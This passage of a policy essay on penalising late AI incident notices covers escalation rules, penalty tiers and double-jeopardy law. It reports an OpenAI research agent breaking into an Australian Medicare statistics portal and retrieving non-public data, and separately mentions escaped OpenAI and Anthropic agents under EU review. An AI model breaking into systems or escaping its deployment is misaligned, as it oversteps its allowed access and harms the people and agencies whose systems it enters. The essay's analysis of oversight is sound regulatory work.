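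Escalation rules, fixed in advance, would make it harder for an authority to settle a late-notice case without examining whether the model is dangerous. For example, an authority could decide that no late-notice case closes until its safety staff have reviewed the model, that a missing risk assessment automatically opens a second case, and that any settlement covers only the notice. The AI Act's procedural rules partly do this. The Commission has to close proceedings by a formal decision, and if they began with a complaint from a company that builds on the model, that company can give its views first. But the rules don't require the Commission to publish the decision, and they don't apply to cases that the AI Office resolves through informal talks before it opens proceedings. Publishing a summary of each resolved case, without trade secrets, would solve much of this problem. An authority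 under pressure could still give weak reasons, but critics would be able to challenge them.

### Disputes over the right tier

Separate tiers give developers a reason to fight over which one applies. Under the FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill, a document 100 days late would cost $1 million in the lower tier and up to $100 million in the higher one. A developer could spend several million dollars on lawyers to stay in the lower tier and still save money. The facts of one case can also fit two kinds of violation. If the Midas Project was right about GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI failed to follow its safety framework, which is a substantive violation, and any public assurance that it had followed the framework may have been a false statement. California's maximum is $1 million per violation for either kind, so neither side would gain much by arguing over which one applies.

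That is the attraction of a single maximum with graded factors, which the EU also uses. But people would then argue over the size of the fine, and the outcome is harder to predict. Facebook could have been fined up to about twice what it paid, and it had no earlier case under the 2004 rules to go by. A developer that has missed its reporting deadline would have the same difficulty predicting its fine when deciding whether to come forward under Article 101.

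Even the number of violations can be disputed. Facebook made one false claim in two documents, a notification form and a later reply, and the European Commission counted two infringements. The Commission's *Opinion of the Advisory Committee on Mergers* (2017) records the committee's agreement that Facebook had been at least negligent in both. With a fixed penalty per violation, a developer that repeated one wrong compute figure in five letters might pay five times as much as one that wrote it once.

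A legislature can reduce these disputes by basing the tiers on documented facts. For example, a true declaration that arrives before the authority has asked about the run could always fall in the lower tier, and the authority would have to prove falsehood or concealment to use the higher one. The Commission could achieve much of the same benefit without changing the law by publishing guidelines on typical amounts, as it has long done for cartel fines. There would still be one maximum, and the Commission could still depart from the guidelines in unusual cases, but a late developer could roughly estimate its fine.

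### Two penalties for one set of facts

Developers may also object that they would be punished twice. The objection is weak if one penalty is for a missing notice and the other is for skipped safety tests, because those are different failures. It is stronger if an authority fines a developer for reporting a run late and later fines it again for concealing the same run.

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a second criminal trial or punishment for the same offence. Courts decide whether the offence is the same mainly by comparing the facts, not the legal labels. They also treat some heavy administrative fines as criminal, and fines under Article 101 could well qualify. In *bpost* (2022), however, the Court of Justice accepted that two authorities could punish the same conduct if clear rules made this foreseeable, the authorities coordinated their cases closely in time, and the total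 punishment matched the seriousness of the offence.

The Commission can avoid most of the difficulty by penalizing both violations in one decision. It did this with the salmon company Marine Harvest, which it fined €10 million for failing to notify it of a purchase and another €10 million for completing the purchase without approval. The company argued that it was being punished twice for the same conduct, but the EU courts upheld both fines.

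If the authority waits to make a single decision, though, it loses the main advantage of copying American tax law, which is being able to charge for lateness at once and investigate concealment afterwards. If a developer's late fine became final in March and a withheld draft of the notice emerged in June, a second fine for the same failure to report might be unlawful. An EU legislature that wanted the staged approach should state in the law that the first charge is provisional and will be deducted from any later penalty for concealment. Courts would probably be more likely to accept that arrangement, but this will remain uncertain until they rule on one.

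American law leaves more room to impose both penalties. The Fifth Amendment bars a second criminal punishment for the same offence, but the Supreme Court held in *Hudson v. United States* (1997) that civil penalties rarely count as criminal punishment. A developer could therefore pay a civil penalty for a false disclosure statement and still face prosecution for lying to a federal agency. If both cases are criminal, courts generally ask whether each offence requires proof of a fact that the other does not. Late reporting and deliberate falsehood would usually pass that test, because neither requires proof of the other.

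### OpenAI's notice to Australia

The clearest AI case of a late report concerns an incident in Australia. An agent that OpenAI had set to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days after the breach |
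|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent entered the portal and retrieved public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff noticed the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirmed that the vulnerability was real | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learned of the incident | 92 |

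Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. (KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) has him dating it to 18 July, but the tabled documents support June.)

OpenAI and the government agree on the central facts. OpenAI acknowledged that its models "took actions we did not intend" and said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The government also said that the agent had not reached personal information. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report the incident and had written to a generic address. The notice may also have been incomplete, since the government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing on 22 September.

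Albanese said an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges over the break-in. Such charges could be hard to prove, because hacking offences usually require intent, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, stressed that nobody had asked the agent to break in. The delay is far easier to prove, since OpenAI's own records show that it knew of the incident by 12 August. But Albanese cited no legal deadline that the company had missed. If the law had set one, Australia could have penalised the late notice separately while the inquiry into the break-in continued.

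The length of the delay would depend on when the deadline started. If OpenAI had owed a report within 72 hours of recording the incident, as a rule like New York's might require, its email would have been at least 26 days late. If the 72 hours had run from the break-in, it would have been 80 days late. But OpenAI found the incident in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, and companies would have less reason to do such reviews if the second rule penalized them for every day since an event they had not noticed.

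The government was slow too. OpenAI's email went unread for about 36 hours, and the Prime Minister's office did not hear of it for another eight days. An authority that fines developers for each day of delay needs someone to read their notices the day they arrive.

In the United States, a group of state attorneys general responded to a security breach involving OpenAI with a letter of demands that alleged broader violations. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* states that the company may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. The letter did not establish a violation or impose a penalty.

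### Early penalties or dialogue first?

In July 2026, shortly before the Commission gained its power to fine, researchers and civil-society groups wrote to its president, Ursula von der Leyen, and to Henna Virkkunen. They urged the Commission to use its new tools "with confidence and resolve" and argued that the regime's credibility depended on penalties in appropriate cases. The signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and several members of the European Parliament, according to CERNAI, a centre at the University of Pavia whose director also signed. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

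A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers, and the European Commission expects its compliance dialogues to intensify now that it can also use formal powers. A good argument for starting with talks while the rules are new is that a provider may explain its compute accounting more openly if a mistake does not lead straight to a fine, and the AI Office can learn where its guidelines are unclear. But a provider could also use the talks to delay enforcement.

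Critics already think enforcement is too slow. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, considers it "not on the level" he would like. In the case over OpenAI's and Anthropic's escaped agents, Bloomberg found the Commission still assessing the companies' answers more than four months after the disclosures. But the legal questions in that case are hard, and a hurried fine might be overturned in court.

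The two camps have less to disagree about when a notice is late. Dialogue is useful for deciding which operations count towards the threshold, but once a clear deadline has passed, there is little left to discuss. A small, predictable penalty would show that the Commission uses its powers while allowing talks about safety to continue. If the penalty were too small, though, companies could treat it as a fee for reporting late.

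This plan may conflict with Touzet's own priorities, because she wants the AI Office's limited staff to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. If ten late-notice cases each took three people three months, they would use 90 person-months, or more than two and a half months of the entire compliance team's time. The AI Office could reduce the burden by offering a lower fine to providers that admit the delay and give up access to the file, as Facebook did. The Commission could announce this discount in its guidelines.
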